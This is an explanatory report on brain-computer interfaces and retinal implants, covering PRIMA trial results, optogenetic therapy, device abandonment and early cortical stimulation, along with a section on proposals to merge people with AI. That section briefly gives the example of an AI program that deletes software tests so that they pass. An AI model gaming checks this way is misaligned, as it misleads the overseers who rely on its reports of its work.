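# Brain-computer links, artificial retinas and the case for merging with AI

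## What brain-computer links are and why they enter the debate about AI

A brain-computer interface (BCI) is a device that records from the nervous system, stimulates it, or both, and exchanges signals with a computer. Engineers and doctors build BCIs mainly for people who have lost a bodily function. Someone with a paralysed hand can use one to close an air-powered glove, and someone who can no longer speak can use one to put words on a screen. Retinal implants, or artificial retinas, belong to the same technology because they stimulate surviving cells in the eye, doing the job of lost light receptors.

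BCIs also come up in arguments about artificial intelligence. Elon Musk, who founded the implant company Neuralink, and Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, have both argued that people would do best to merge with AI, with brain implants as one way to do it.

Brain-computer links have no agreed definition. GAO's *Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2024), a technology assessment by the audit office of the US Congress, covers only devices that let a person control something with brain signals, and leaves out devices that stimulate the brain. A wider definition that includes them suits the AI debate better, because proposals to join a mind to a machine need signals to travel both ways.

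According to GAO, a computer science professor coined the term "brain-computer interface" (BCI) in the early 1970s, researchers had people use wearable devices to pick letters on a screen in the 1980s, and the first person received an implanted BCI in the late 1990s. Few people have received one since. In *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces*, Xing, Zhang and Tu (2026) cite one count of 67 implanted people in long-term trials between 1998 and 2023, and a broader count of 214 patients.

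BCI implants have only just gone on sale. In December 2024, GAO reported that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had not authorised any implant for use as a BCI. *From deep brain stimulation to brain–computer interfaces* reports that the FDA cleared a device from Precision Neuroscience in 2025. In March 2026, China's regulator approved NEO, a coin-sized implant for people with spinal cord injuries. Dhawan (2026), in *China’s First Commercial Brain Implant Shows Why Neurotechnology Needs Governance*, calls it the first invasive BCI for movement approved anywhere for routine use outside a trial. That July, China Daily's *BCI implant offers hope to paralyzed patients* (2026) reported on a patient in Shanghai who was the first person to receive a commercially approved implant.

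### Spikes and electrodes

A nerve cell, or neuron, maintains a voltage across its outer membrane, and input from other cells pushes that voltage up or down. When the voltage reaches a threshold, the cell fires. Sodium ions rush in, potassium ions flow out more slowly, and the event is over in about two milliseconds. Nerve cells signal to one another with these pulses, called spikes. The voltage inside the cell swings by tens of millivolts during a spike. An electrode in the surrounding fluid picks up only tens to hundreds of microvolts, according to *Revealing neuronal function through microelectrode array recordings*.

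The signal also fades quickly with distance. *Past, present and future of spike sorting techniques* gives approximate limits. Within about 50 micrometres of the electrode's tip, less than the width of a typical hair, spikes are large enough for software to work out which cell produced each one. Out to about 140 micrometres, spikes still rise above the noise, but the software cannot tell the cells apart. Beyond that, spikes are lost in the noise. The same electrode also registers much slower voltage changes, called the local field potential, which reflect the combined activity of many cells.

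Researchers disagree about how far away an electrode can detect a neuron's spikes. *Validating silicon polytrodes with paired juxtacellular recordings* notes that some teams report spikes from more than 100 micrometres away, while models and careful measurements put the limit nearer 50. In its own recordings, which paired a probe with a second electrode right beside the cell, the most distant large spike came from 48 micrometres away. The paper suggests that both may be right, because a probe that lies along a neuron's longest branch can detect that neuron from unusually far away. Either way, an electrode has to be inside the brain tissue, very near the cells, to follow them one by one, so following a great many cells requires a great many electrodes.

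### Reading and writing

Reading is recording neural activity. Writing is changing it, by electrical, optical or other stimulation.

A speech implant reads signals from the brain. News India Times' *She lost her voice* describes a 68-year-old woman whose motor neuron disease has made her speech hard to understand. Her implant, made by the company Paradromics, has more than 400 electrodes in a brain region that controls speech. When she tries to say "p", her muscles fail to produce a clear sound, but the brain cells that direct those muscles are still active in a recognisable pattern. A program called a decoder identifies the sounds from such patterns and assembles them into words and sentences. Every decoder has to adapt to its user because no two people's signals are alike. GAO describes this calibration as very time-consuming, though AI has shortened it.

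Deep brain stimulation, which eases Parkinson's symptoms through implanted electrodes, and retinal implants both write to the nervous system. Some newer devices both read and write, decoding neural activity and sending information back by stimulation. Skill at reading does not carry over to writing. A decoder can learn by trial and error which word a person meant, even from messy recordings, but a stimulating electrode has to cause activity the brain can use, which is a different and possibly harder problem.

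Sending signals into the brain carries its own risks. Xing and colleagues describe five people who received brain stimulation over 2 to 10 years. On 53 occasions a sensation outlasted the stimulation, usually by less than ten seconds, and none of these sensations was painful. The sessions were intermittent and closely supervised, so the results do not show that stimulation all day, every day would be safe.

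### Where the electrodes go

Electrodes can sit on the scalp, in a blood vessel, on the surface of the brain or in the brain tissue. In general, electrodes closer to the cells give a more detailed signal but require more surgery. *Signal properties and stability of a chronically implanted endovascular brain computer interface* (Chetty, Kacker and colleagues, 2025) describes this trade-off for implants, and *Measuring motor intent for BCI control* (Chetty, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) gives distances for the scalp and the blood vessel.

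| Device | Distance from the cells | What it registers | Coverage | Surgery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalp cap | 14–20 mm from the cortex, the brain's outer layer | Weak, blurred activity of large populations | Most of the head | None |
| Blood-vessel implant | About 6 mm from the cortex on average, measured from the middle of the device | Field potentials | About 25 mm along one vein | Catheter through a vein in the neck |
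| Brain-surface implant | On the cortex, or just outside the membrane that covers it | Field potentials | The area under the electrodes | An opening in the skull |
| Penetrating implant | Within the tissue, micrometres from some cells | Single spikes and field potentials | A small patch | Openings in the skull and the membrane |

Scalp recording, or electroencephalography (EEG), carries virtually no risk of injury, as *Motor activity in gamma and high gamma bands recorded with a Stentrode* notes. But bone and skin weaken the signal and blur it, blinks and clenched jaws obscure it, and somebody has to help fit the cap every day. Other wearable devices use infrared light to track blood oxygen, or measure the brain's magnetic fields. None of these methods can pick out individual neurons through the skull.

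The best-known blood-vessel device is Synchron's Stentrode, a mesh tube with 16 electrodes. Doctors guide it through the jugular vein into a large vein along the top of the brain, next to the areas that control movement. In the 2026 comparison by Chetty and colleagues, one man with the paralysing disease ALS wore an EEG cap while his Stentrode was recording. When he tried to move his ankles, the signal changed more strongly in the implant's channels than in the cap's, though only in some frequency bands and conditions. Neither device showed a significant difference in location between left and right ankle movements. The result is suggestive at most, because the comparison had only one participant and some of its authors work for Synchron. The participants in the 2025 study used their implants at home to issue one command, much like a mouse click, and their signals stayed mostly steady for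 up to a year.

Surface implants rest above or below the dura, the tough membrane around the brain. NEO has eight sensors above it. Xing and colleagues describe a woman in Utrecht who used a surface implant at home for almost seven years. For more than three of those years, it was her only way to start a conversation. She stopped using it when control became unreliable, although nobody found a technical fault.

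Penetrating implants are the only ones that detect the spikes of individual neurons. A widely used model has 96 electrodes, and *Brain-computer interface*, a review for clinicians, dates its first use in a patient to 2004. These implants cover less of the brain than other types, and decoders that depend on spikes usually need frequent recalibration. The longest safety record comes from BrainGate, a US research programme. Its investigators followed 14 people for a total of 12,203 days and attributed 68 adverse events to the device, six of them serious. About half were skin problems around the incision or the connector that passes through the scalp. No participant had an infection inside the skull that required hospital treatment. However, another team examined 980 electrodes that had spent between two and a half and six years in three people's brains and found damage to the coatings, insulation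 and tips.

Xing and colleagues conclude that the study groups are too small, and the methods of counting too different, to call any of these designs generally safe. *Emerging Neural Recording and Neurostimulation Technologies Based on Brain–Computer Interface* ranks the devices by safety and credits blood-vessel implants with significant advantages. This is plausible for the operation, since nobody has to open the skull, but the data don't establish that living with the implant is safer. The first safety trial of the Stentrode, a blood-vessel implant, followed four people for a year and found no blocked veins and only mild side effects. However, the participants were taking drugs to prevent clots, and a year is too short to show how the vein responds later or whether doctors can remove the device.

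### Restoring a function and enhancing a healthy person

Nearly all of this work aims at restoration, the return of an ability lost to illness or injury. Enhancement means raising a healthy person's abilities above their normal level. UNESCO, whose member states adopted a Recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology in November 2025, describes enhancement as going "beyond what is therapeutically necessary".

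An implant that restores a lost ability can be worthwhile while doing much less than one meant to enhance a healthy person. Restorative uses can be narrow, as the rules for NEO show. According to ECNS's *China approves world's first invasive BCI medical device* (2026), a patient must be between 18 and 60, have had a particular kind of neck injury for more than a year, and be unable to grasp while keeping some use of the upper arm. For such a person, a clumsy grip is a large gain. A healthy person already has two good hands, a voice and a keyboard, so an implant would have to outdo all of these by enough to justify brain surgery. GAO reports that the surgical risks limit trials of implants to people with severe disabilities.

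The newest demonstrations can make the gap look smaller than it is. Chip.pl's *Neuralink połączył mózg człowieka ze sztuczną inteligencją. Pacjent zaczął nią sterować* (2026) reports that in late 2026 a participant in a Neuralink speech trial used his implant to give orders to Grok, an AI agent that carries out tasks on a computer. This literally linked a brain to an AI system, but it gave the man access to a tool that anyone who can type or talk can already use. The system was also a prototype with one user, and Neuralink has published no figures for its speed or accuracy.

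### Three ways BCIs could matter for AI

Long (2021), in *Using Brain-Computer Interfaces to get more data for AI alignment*, divides the possibilities in a way that has held up well, and credits the division to an unpublished draft by Borg and Sandberg.

One possibility is that BCIs will enhance people by giving them new senses or improving their thinking. Long points to an experiment in which an implant let rats detect infrared light. *Distillation of Neurotech and Alignment Workshop January 2023* lists two uses for such enhancements, staying ahead of AI and finding ways to make it safe sooner. In both cases the person becomes more capable but remains a separate agent.

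Merging goes further by joining a human mind and an AI system so closely that they act as one agent. Musk said in 2016 that this would remove the worry about a dictatorial AI, because "we are the AI collectively". In *The Merge*, a feature for LIFE magazine, Vance still ties that vision to Neuralink, whose first patient uses his implant to move a cursor. It is unclear exactly what would count as a merge. Altman's version includes both putting electrodes in the brain and becoming very close friends with a chatbot. Long found the idea unpopular among AI safety researchers and could not say what it would look like in practice.

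The remaining possibility is to use BCIs as a source of data. Developers try to teach AI systems what people value, mostly from what people write and choose, and brain recordings might add to that evidence. This proposal has the lowest hardware requirements. Long thinks reading brain activity would be enough, perhaps even with existing wearable devices. Enhancement and merging would also require writing signals to the brain, and he expects any merge to depend on breakthroughs in implant materials and surgery.

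All three proposals respond to a worry about misaligned AI, which means AI whose goals differ from those its developers or users intend. A system can be misaligned without being hostile. For example, a program asked to make a set of software tests pass is misaligned in a small way if it deletes the tests instead. More capable systems are a greater worry because they could do more damage and might be harder to stop. Human oversight is people's ability to know what an AI system is doing, judge it, and correct or stop it.

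Supporters of merging argue that AI will become so much faster and more capable than people that they will lose their say in events unless they become part of it. Critics reply that people can oversee AI without an implant and without matching its abilities, by testing it, limiting what it may do, and using other AI systems to help check its work. They add that a link could make matters worse because it would give a misaligned system access to the user's brain, an objection raised in one response to *Brain computer interfaces and brain organoids in AI*.

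## How artificial retinas work and how much sight they restore

A retinal implant sends signals into the nervous system through the eye, so surgeons can fit it without opening the skull. Because its users could once see, the nerve fibres from eye to brain are already in place, and the device has to replace only the first step, turning light into nerve signals. Even so, the sight it restores is coarse. The most successful model, PRIMA, lets some people who had lost the centre of their vision read again, though slowly and mostly using a camera zoom.

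### From light to perception

In a healthy eye, the cornea and lens focus an image on the retina, a thin sheet of nerve tissue lining the back of the eye. The light crosses nearly the whole sheet before it reaches the photoreceptors, the light-sensitive cells at the rear. These cells turn the light into an electrical signal and pass it forward to bipolar cells, which pass it to ganglion cells at the front of the retina. Horizontal and amacrine cells link neighbouring pathways and adjust the signals, for instance by strengthening the contrast at an edge. Photoreceptors and most bipolar cells signal with smooth changes in voltage, but ganglion cells fire spikes, which travel along their fibres across the front of the retina and through the optic nerve to the brain.

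The retina is laid out like a map. Neighbouring points in a scene fall on neighbouring photoreceptors, and the brain treats spikes from a given ganglion cell as light from that cell's part of the scene. If an electrode makes the cell fire, the person sees a spot of light there, called a phosphene, even in complete darkness. The map is finest in the macula, the central area that people use to read and recognise faces.

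Two groups of diseases destroy photoreceptors but leave much of the rest of the retina intact. Retinitis pigmentosa is a family of inherited disorders that usually take night vision and side vision first. Nanoscope Therapeutics (2026), a company developing a treatment, links it to more than 1,000 mutations in over 100 genes and says it affects more than 100,000 people in the United States. Age-related macular degeneration (AMD) damages central vision. In its advanced "dry" form, geographic atrophy, the photoreceptors of the macula gradually die and a blind patch spreads from the middle of the view, while blurry side vision remains. *Simultaneous perception of prosthetic and natural vision in AMD patients* reports that more than 15% of Americans over 80 have some form of AMD, and that the inner cells of the retina largely survive in geographic atrophy.

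A retinal implant stimulates those surviving bipolar and ganglion cells. Someone whose optic nerve has died would need a device further along the visual pathway, such as an implant in the visual cortex.

### On the retina or under it

Argus II, made by the Californian company Second Sight, was the first retinal implant on the US market. The FDA approved it in 2013 for advanced retinitis pigmentosa, more than a decade before China approved NEO for paralysis. Developing Argus II took over 20 years and cost more than $200 million, half of it public money, according to Scientific American's *FDA Approves First Retinal Implant*.

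Surgeons fixed Argus II to the front of the retina, against the ganglion cells. It had 60 electrodes, each 200 micrometres wide, on a sheet about 4 by 5 millimetres. A camera on a pair of glasses sent images wirelessly to electronics stitched to the outside of the eyeball, and a cable carried the signal through the wall of the eye. Frank Brodie, medical director for vision at Science Corporation, which makes PRIMA, described this hardware in an interview with the trade journal Retinal Physician.

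Sixty electrodes could produce only a very crude image, and their position made it worse. The fibres of distant ganglion cells run across the front of the retina, beneath the electrodes, on their way to the optic nerve. A pulse meant for one spot also excites these passing fibres, and the brain places the resulting light where the fibres begin, so the user sees a smear instead of a dot. Stimulating ganglion cells directly also skips the processing that the retina's middle layers normally do.

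Brodie, who works for a competitor, says Argus II users saw phosphenes and could not make out letters of any size. *Vision Restoration with the PRIMA System in Geographic Atrophy Due to AMD* (Holz, Le Mer and colleagues, 2025) puts the best acuity reported for the device at roughly 20/1260, which is slightly better than he describes. A person with that acuity has to stand 20 feet from a pattern to resolve what someone with normal sight could resolve from 1,260 feet.

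The alternative is to place the implant behind the retina, in the space the photoreceptors once filled. Electrodes there face the bipolar cells, so the signal still passes through the retina's own circuits before it reaches the ganglion cells. But the operation is harder, and *An update on visual prosthesis* lists raised pressure in the eye, bleeding and retinal detachment among its risks.

The German-made Alpha IMS and its successor, Alpha AMS, were implanted under the retina. Light sensors on their chips picked up the image formed by the eye's lens, so the devices needed no camera. Wearers could look around by moving their eyes, whereas Argus II users had to turn their heads to aim the camera. Researchers tried Alpha AMS in 15 people blind from inherited retinal disease. Both Alpha devices needed a power cable through the wall of the eye, which PRIMA's designers set out to remove.

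A few groups have put electrodes deeper still, behind the layer of blood vessels that feeds the retina. Holz and colleagues describe one such device, which had 44 channels and far worse resolution than Argus II. As with electrodes in the brain, a few hundred micrometres of extra distance from the target cells greatly reduces detail.

### How PRIMA turns light into a signal

PRIMA has three parts: a pair of glasses, a pocket-sized processor and a chip under the retina. The picture goes through them in this order:

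1. A camera in the glasses films the scene.
2. The processor adjusts brightness and contrast, and enlarges the image by up to 12 times if the wearer chooses.
3. A projector in the glasses beams the result through the pupil and onto the chip, 30 times a second, as near-infrared light with a wavelength of 880 nanometres.
4. Each of the chip's 378 pixels converts the light that lands on it into a pulse of electric current.
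5. The current stimulates nearby bipolar cells, which pass the signal to the ganglion cells and so to the brain.

The chip is 2 millimetres square and 30 micrometres thick. Each pixel turns light into electric current, like a solar panel. *Maximizing the fidelity of a photovoltaic subretinal prosthesis for human patients* describes a pixel as having two light-sensitive diodes in series, a resistor, a central electrode that delivers the current, and a second electrode that collects it. Holz and colleagues report that the second electrode forms a mesh around the pixel. The projected light supplies the picture and the power, so the chip needs no battery or wire.

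Daylight is too weak to drive the pixels, so the glasses project a much brighter image in near-infrared, which the healthy photoreceptors around the blind patch do not respond to. Visible light that bright would overwhelm them. The lenses are clear, so the wearer keeps natural side vision and sees the artificial image in the middle of it.

The projector signals brightness by varying the length of each pulse, from 0.7 to 9.8 milliseconds in 14 steps. *Simulation of prosthetic vision with the PRIMA system* (Kochnev Goldstein, Park and colleagues, 2026) reports that users can distinguish up to seven shades, all variations of white. Users describe smooth, continuous white lines rather than a grid of dots, even though the current under their retinas comes from separate pixels. The researchers do not know which part of the visual system fills the gaps, but they suspect that small eye movements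 and the brain's tendency to complete familiar shapes help.

### What a 100-micrometre pixel can resolve

Eye doctors measure acuity by the smallest gap a person can detect, such as the break in a letter C. They express the gap as an angle at the eye, in arcminutes, or sixtieths of a degree. A person with normal (20/20) vision can detect a gap of one arcminute. The logMAR scale is the base-10 logarithm of this minimum angle of resolution, so 20/20 is 0, a gap ten times larger is 1, and higher numbers mean worse sight. On the chart used in trials, each line is worth 0.1 logMAR and each of its five letters 0.02. A patient who improves by 0.2 logMAR can read ten more letters and see details about a third smaller than before.

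Pixel size limits the visual acuity an implant can restore. One degree of the visual scene covers about 288 micrometres of human retina, so a pixel 100 micrometres wide covers 100/288 of a degree, or about 21 arcminutes. To detect a gap in a line, the wearer needs roughly one dark pixel between two bright ones, so the smallest visible gap is also about 21 arcminutes. That is about 21 times the smallest gap visible with normal 20/20 vision, which corresponds to an acuity of about 20/420.

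Kochnev Goldstein and colleagues reach the same figure by starting from normal vision, which distinguishes 30 pairs of dark and light stripes per degree. Each pair needs at least two pixels, and one degree covers 288 micrometres of retina, so an implant would need pixels of 288 ÷ 30 ÷ 2 = 4.8 micrometres to match normal vision. PRIMA's pixels are about 21 times wider.

| logMAR | Smallest visible gap | Snellen acuity | Where it applies |
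|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 arcminute | 20/20 | Normal vision |
| 1.0 | 10 arcminutes | 20/200 | Usual US threshold for legal blindness |
| 1.2 | 16 arcminutes | 20/320 | Best sight allowed in the treated eye at entry to the PRIMA trial |
| 1.32 | 21 arcminutes | 20/417 | PRIMA without zoom |
| 1.8 | 63 arcminutes | 20/1260 | Best reported for Argus II |

People can reach the resolution limit set by the pixels. Holz and colleagues projected the letter C straight onto the chip, with no camera, zoom or image processing, and measured an average acuity of 1.32 logMAR, which matches the calculated limit. This suggests that the pixels, rather than the damaged retina or the brain, limited the average user's acuity. The best users could resolve gaps slightly smaller than one pixel. Small eye movements sample the image from several positions, which can improve resolution by up to about 30%.

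Zoom lets the wearer read print that would otherwise be too small. If the processor enlarges the camera image ten times, print that would need 20/42 vision appears on the chip as large as print that needs 20/420. Participants in the trial did read print that small. But the chip still has only 378 pixels, so zooming in narrows the view. The chip spans about 7 degrees, which at a reading distance of 40 centimetres covers a strip of page about 5 centimetres wide, or 5 millimetres at tenfold zoom. A letter at the limit of legibility is five pixels tall on a grid about 20 pixels across, so at most about four such letters fit side by side.

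The lack of detail affects faces most, and patients ask to see faces more than almost anything else. Kochnev Goldstein and colleagues report that three PRIMA users described faces in terms such as "cloud white" or "completely blurred", though they could partly make out the outline, hair and nose. The researchers built a simulation of PRIMA vision and used face-tracking software to darken and thicken eyebrows, irises and lips before the image reached the simulated chip. Sixteen sighted students who viewed the simulation recognised emotions better and faster with these changes. No PRIMA user has shown the same benefit yet, and the simulation relies on a guess about how implants distort contrast. If the method works, existing users could get it as a software update.

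Smaller pixels are the more obvious remedy. *Enhancing prosthetic vision by upgrade of a subretinal photovoltaic implant in situ* describes rats whose implants were replaced after six weeks with chips that had 22-micrometre pixels. The rats could then resolve stripes down to 28 micrometres, which is about the limit of their natural sight. In a human eye, pixels of this size would in theory give about 20/90 vision.

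Experts disagree about how much further this can go. Geekweek's *Cierpi na chorobę Stargardta. Jako pierwszy dostał przywracający wzrok chip* (2026) reports that Max Hodak, who runs Science Corporation, expects to approach natural acuity within five years. José-Alain Sahel, a senior investigator on the PRIMA trial, told the University of Pittsburgh School of Medicine that he does not think an implant alone will ever restore full 20/20 vision. Sahel's view is more plausible, at least over Hodak's five years, because 20/20 vision would require pixels of about 4.8 micrometres. More than 160,000 of these would have to fit into the area where PRIMA has 378, and each would have to stimulate its own few cells without disturbing the neighbouring ones.

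### The PRIMA trial

Holz and colleagues tested PRIMA in 38 people at 17 sites in five European countries, and the *New England Journal of Medicine* published the results in October 2025. The participants were 79 years old on average, and all had geographic atrophy in both eyes. The trial had a single group and was open-label, so everyone knew who had the implant. The researchers compared each person's score with their score before surgery, and counted a gain of 0.2 logMAR as clinically meaningful.

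The researchers could assess 32 of the 38 people after twelve months. Three had died, one had withdrawn and two were unavailable. Of those assessed, 26 (81%) had improved by at least 0.2 logMAR. Using statistical estimates for the missing scores, the researchers put the figure for the whole group at 80%. Counting all six missing people as failures gives 68%.

Participants gained an average of 0.51 logMAR, or about 25 letters, when they could choose whether to wear the glasses for the test. The largest gain was 59 letters, but at least one person scored 16 letters worse with the glasses on than before the operation.

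A single-group trial cannot rule out that people improved for some other reason, such as practice with the eye chart. Practice should also have improved scores with the glasses off, but without them the treated eyes scored the same on average as before surgery. Extra effort is harder to rule out, because participants knew when they were using the device and had undergone surgery to get it.

Magnification is a bigger problem for interpreting the result. Without zoom, the chip gives about 1.3 logMAR, and Holz and colleagues acknowledge that the participants' own side vision was already about that good. Most of the gain on the chart must therefore come from zoom and image processing. The trial did not test natural side vision with an equally strong electronic magnifier, so it does not show how much the implant adds beyond magnification alone.

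The researchers reply that implantable telescopes, which enlarge the image for the healthy retina around the blind patch, typically improve visual acuity by 0.24 logMAR, about half as much as PRIMA. Telescopes also magnify the whole view, while PRIMA enlarges only the centre and leaves side vision unchanged, making it easier to read a sign and keep walking. But the telescope figure comes from a different study with different patients, so a direct comparison would be much stronger evidence.

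Training also matters. At six months, 20 of 35 people had reached the 0.2 threshold. The average gain with the glasses rose from 0.32 logMAR at six months to 0.49 at twelve. Brodie says users have to learn to direct their gaze so the projected light falls on the chip. Science Corporation is developing glasses that track the pupil, which may make this easier.

There is less evidence that PRIMA helps in daily life. At twelve months, 27 of the 32 said they could read letters, numbers or words at home with it, and 22 reported medium or high satisfaction. Sahel says some are reading pages of a book. In BrightFocus Foundation's *PRIMA implant brings vision restoration within reach*, Brodie says patients can read again but "not fast, not quickly". Scores on a standard questionnaire about how poor sight affects everyday life did not change significantly. The researchers say the trial was too small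 to detect a change and the questionnaire may not suit people with such low vision. Both explanations are reasonable, but it is still unclear whether a better score on an eye chart makes everyday life easier.

The operation carries serious risks. Nineteen of the 38 participants had a total of 26 serious adverse events, the most common of which was raised pressure in the eye. Others included tears or holes in the retina and bleeding beneath it. Holz and colleagues classed four events as severe, including a retinal detachment, but attributed none of the 26 to the device alone. Twenty-one occurred within two months of surgery, and 20 of those resolved within a further two months. The area of dead retina also grew by 8.5 square millimetres in the treated eyes, compared with 2.5 in the untreated ones, a difference the researchers attribute to the surgery. They found no loss of natural acuity on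 average, but follow-up is due to run to three years, and the extra damage is a good reason to wait for those results.

Science Corporation designed the trial, helped fund it and analysed the data. A separate safety board reviewed the results and concluded that the benefits outweighed the risks. Nitish Mehta, a retina specialist at NYU Langone who was not involved in the study, told Retinal Physician that he broadly agreed, provided doctors choose the right patients. He also asked for more data.

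European regulators approved PRIMA before the three-year results were available. In July 2026, Science Corporation's *Science Corp. Announces European Commercial Launch of PRIMA* reported that the system had a CE mark covering 30 countries. Medical devices need this mark to be sold in Europe. PCtipp's *Bionisches Sehen* reported in September that applications for insurance cover were still under way and that the first commercial operation, expected in Germany, had not yet taken place.

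The FDA has not approved PRIMA. That same July it granted two Humanitarian Use Device designations, one for people blinded in both eyes by geographic atrophy and one for Stargardt disease, an inherited loss of central vision. The FDA must still review the device and grant an exemption before sales can begin, according to *PRIMA Has Received Humanitarian Use Device Designations* (Brodie, 2026). A Stargardt trial has started in Sydney. *Science Corporation implants PRIMA in patient with Stargardt disease* (UA.News, 2026) reports the manufacturer's account that its first patient saw a letter in one training session and read a word in the next. This is encouraging, but it is only one person's experience.

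### Making surviving cells sensitive to light

Optogenetic gene therapy makes surviving retinal cells respond to light, so they can do the photoreceptors' job without a chip. A doctor injects the eye with a harmless virus that carries a gene for a light-sensitive protein into those cells. The treatment does not repair the faulty gene behind the disease, so in principle it can work for any of the thousand or more mutations that cause retinitis pigmentosa.

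Early versions needed more light than an ordinary scene provides. *Retinitis Pigmentosa*, a review of treatments for the disease, describes a blind patient who regained partial sight from a protein called ChrimsonR, but only while wearing goggles that brightened the scene and converted it to the right colour. In a trial of the same protein, two patients could find and touch small objects on a table.

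MCO-010, from Nanoscope Therapeutics, is further along and works without goggles. It is given as a single injection and targets bipolar cells, as PRIMA does. Unlike PRIMA, it has been tested in a randomised controlled trial. The trial, RESTORE, enrolled 27 people with advanced retinitis pigmentosa and acuity no better than 20/1600, according to the trade journal Ophthalmology Management. Nine received a high dose, nine a low dose and nine a sham treatment.

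After a year, the two treated groups had gained an average of 0.337 and 0.382 logMAR (17 and 19 letters on an eye chart), against 0.050 (two or three letters) in the sham group. The sources disagree over which dose did better. *Novel Therapies for Inherited Retinal Dystrophies* reports the larger gain for the low dose, while Retinal Physician's *Optogenetic therapy shows promise for retinitis pigmentosa* reports the smaller one, 0.337, for that dose. The difference between doses means little with only nine people in each group.

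It is less clear whether the benefit lasts. HCPLive's *MCO-010 significantly improves visual acuity in retinitis pigmentosa* reports that only the high dose still had a statistically significant effect at week 76, and that about 30% of treated patients, which would be five or six people, kept a meaningful gain at week 100. The newest data, from a conference talk on the follow-up study, look better. Ophthalmology Times' *ASRS 2026* reported in July 2026 that patients had gained an average of about three lines after three years. But a few large gains could produce that average even if many patients had no benefit, so the share of patients who improved would be more informative.

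Safety looks good so far, with no serious adverse events. However, ESCRS's *MCO-010 Optogenetic Therapy for Vision Restoration* reports mild or moderate inflammation in six of the nine low-dose patients and raised eye pressure in four of the nine patients at each dose. By November 2026, regulators in the United States and Japan were reviewing the treatment, according to Nanoscope Therapeutics.

Gene therapy turns every treated bipolar cell into a light sensor, so it isn't limited by 100-micrometre pixels and could in theory give much sharper sight than a chip, but it has not done so yet. A patient who starts at 20/1600 and gains 0.35 logMAR ends up at about 20/700, which may be enough to find a doorway but is far from enough to read ordinary print. PRIMA's users score better, but they have a different disease, began with better sight and had a zoom function, so the two sets of results are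 weak evidence about which method is better.

### When the maker withdraws support

More than 350 people received Argus II. Second Sight began to phase it out in 2019 and ran into severe financial trouble the following year. In early 2022 the company was planning to merge with a biopharmaceutical firm that did not make eye implants. Fierce Biotech's *'Fantastic technology and a lousy company'* summarises an investigation by the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, which found that users still had the implants in their eyes but no longer had the support and upgrades they had expected.

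One of them was Barbara Campbell, whose story is in an extract from the investigation quoted in Pixel Envy's *Second Sight’s Retinal Implants Are Now Obsolete and Unsupported*. She had used her implant for four years. While changing trains in a New York subway station at rush hour, she was about to go down a flight of stairs when she heard a few beeps and the system shut down.

Patient Safety Learning's *Bionic eyes* reports that another user, Ross Doerr, said Second Sight did not contact its patients after its financial difficulties. The company had promised him lifetime support. He told the radio programme Science Friday that this turned out to mean the lifetime of the company, not of the product or its user.

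For these users, a single broken wire could permanently end their artificial sight. A dead implant could also cause medical complications or interfere with MRI scans, and removing it could be painful or expensive, according to an IEEE Spectrum passage quoted in Boing Boing's *Bionic eye company going out of business* (2022).

The failure of Argus II was as much commercial as technical, and a better chip would not prevent it from happening again. Sandberg, in *Your eyes will be discontinued*, asks what a company owes to people once its product has become part of their bodies. The FDA's record for Argus II now names a different company, Cortigent, but that change does not by itself provide users with spare parts.

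PRIMA avoids some of the hardware risk because it has no cable or battery inside the eye. A surgeon might also be able to replace a failed chip, as researchers have done in rats, though by the time of the trial report nobody had removed one from a person. But the chip works only with the glasses and processor, which come from one manufacturer. The French company Pixium Vision developed PRIMA and took it into human trials, and Science Corporation bought it in April 2024 while three clinical studies were still running, according to New Atlas' *Wireless retinal implant approved for sale across 30 countries*. Users need Science Corporation, or a successor willing to support the implant, to stay in business for as long as they use it.

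## Writing signals into the brain itself: sight, touch and memory

People who have lost the optic nerve, or both eyes, cannot use a retinal implant such as PRIMA, so researchers are trying to stimulate the visual cortex, the area at the back of the brain that processes sight. They have also stimulated other brain areas to restore touch and improve memory. The results so far are simple patterns of light, touch sensations that help a person use a robotic arm, and better memory scores in some patients. None of these experiments has put a detailed picture, a fact or a skill into anyone's brain.

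### What a pulse of current does

A stimulating pulse usually starts with a negative current. This lowers the voltage of the fluid just outside nearby neurons, which brings the voltage across their membranes closer to the threshold for a spike. A positive current with the same total charge follows, so that charge does not build up and damage the tissue. *Intracortical Microstimulation in Brain–Computer Interfaces* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reviews the use of electrodes inside the cortex. Studies of human touch have used currents of 2 to 100 microamps, with each phase lasting about 200 microseconds.

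Researchers first pictured electrical stimulation as activating a ball of cells around the electrode's tip. In their formula, *I* = *kr*², *I* is the current, *r* is the distance it reaches and *k* is a constant, so reaching twice as far takes four times the current.

Harvard Medical School's *Scientists Get First Close Look at Stimulated Brain* (2009) describes an experiment in which Mark Histed and colleagues used a microscope technique to see which neurons responded to electrical stimulation. Even weak currents activated a sparse scatter of neurons, some of them millimetres from the electrode. This is probably because the current excites axons, the long fibres that carry spikes, within a few tens of micrometres of the electrode's tip, and these axons belong to cells in many different places. Argus II had a similar problem in the eye, where it also stimulated passing fibres.

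More current activates more neurons. It does not make each neuron respond more strongly, because each pulse nearly always triggers one spike or none. In the visual cortex, activating more neurons makes a phosphene brighter and larger, as Fine and Boynton explain in *A virtual patient simulation modeling the neural and perceptual effects* (2024).

Neurons in the visual cortex differ in the angle of edge they respond to, which eye they respond to more strongly, and whether they respond more to light or dark. A real scene activates only some of them. A single electrode has little control over which neurons fire, and it makes the ones it activates fire together.

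### From spots of light to simple shapes

Like the retina, the visual cortex is laid out as a map of the visual field, so an electrode's position determines where its phosphene appears. But experiments since the 1960s suggest that forming a picture takes more than having enough electrodes and lighting them like bulbs on a scoreboard.

*Playing the electric light orchestra* describes a prototype that used six electrodes on the surface of the cortex to present braille letters. The user read them with 73–85% accuracy. Braille suits such a device unusually well because each letter is a pattern of up to six dots.

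Orion, from the company that abandoned Argus II, has 60 surface electrodes. According to *Advances in neuroprostheses*, blind users could locate targets the size of a fist and detect a moving bar. But when researchers switched on several electrodes at once, the phosphenes usually merged into larger blobs. Stimulating the electrodes one after another, as if tracing a letter, worked better. In one test each electrode was on for 50 milliseconds, with a 50-millisecond gap before the next, so a shape made of ten points would take almost a second, which is too slow for an object that moves or changes shape.

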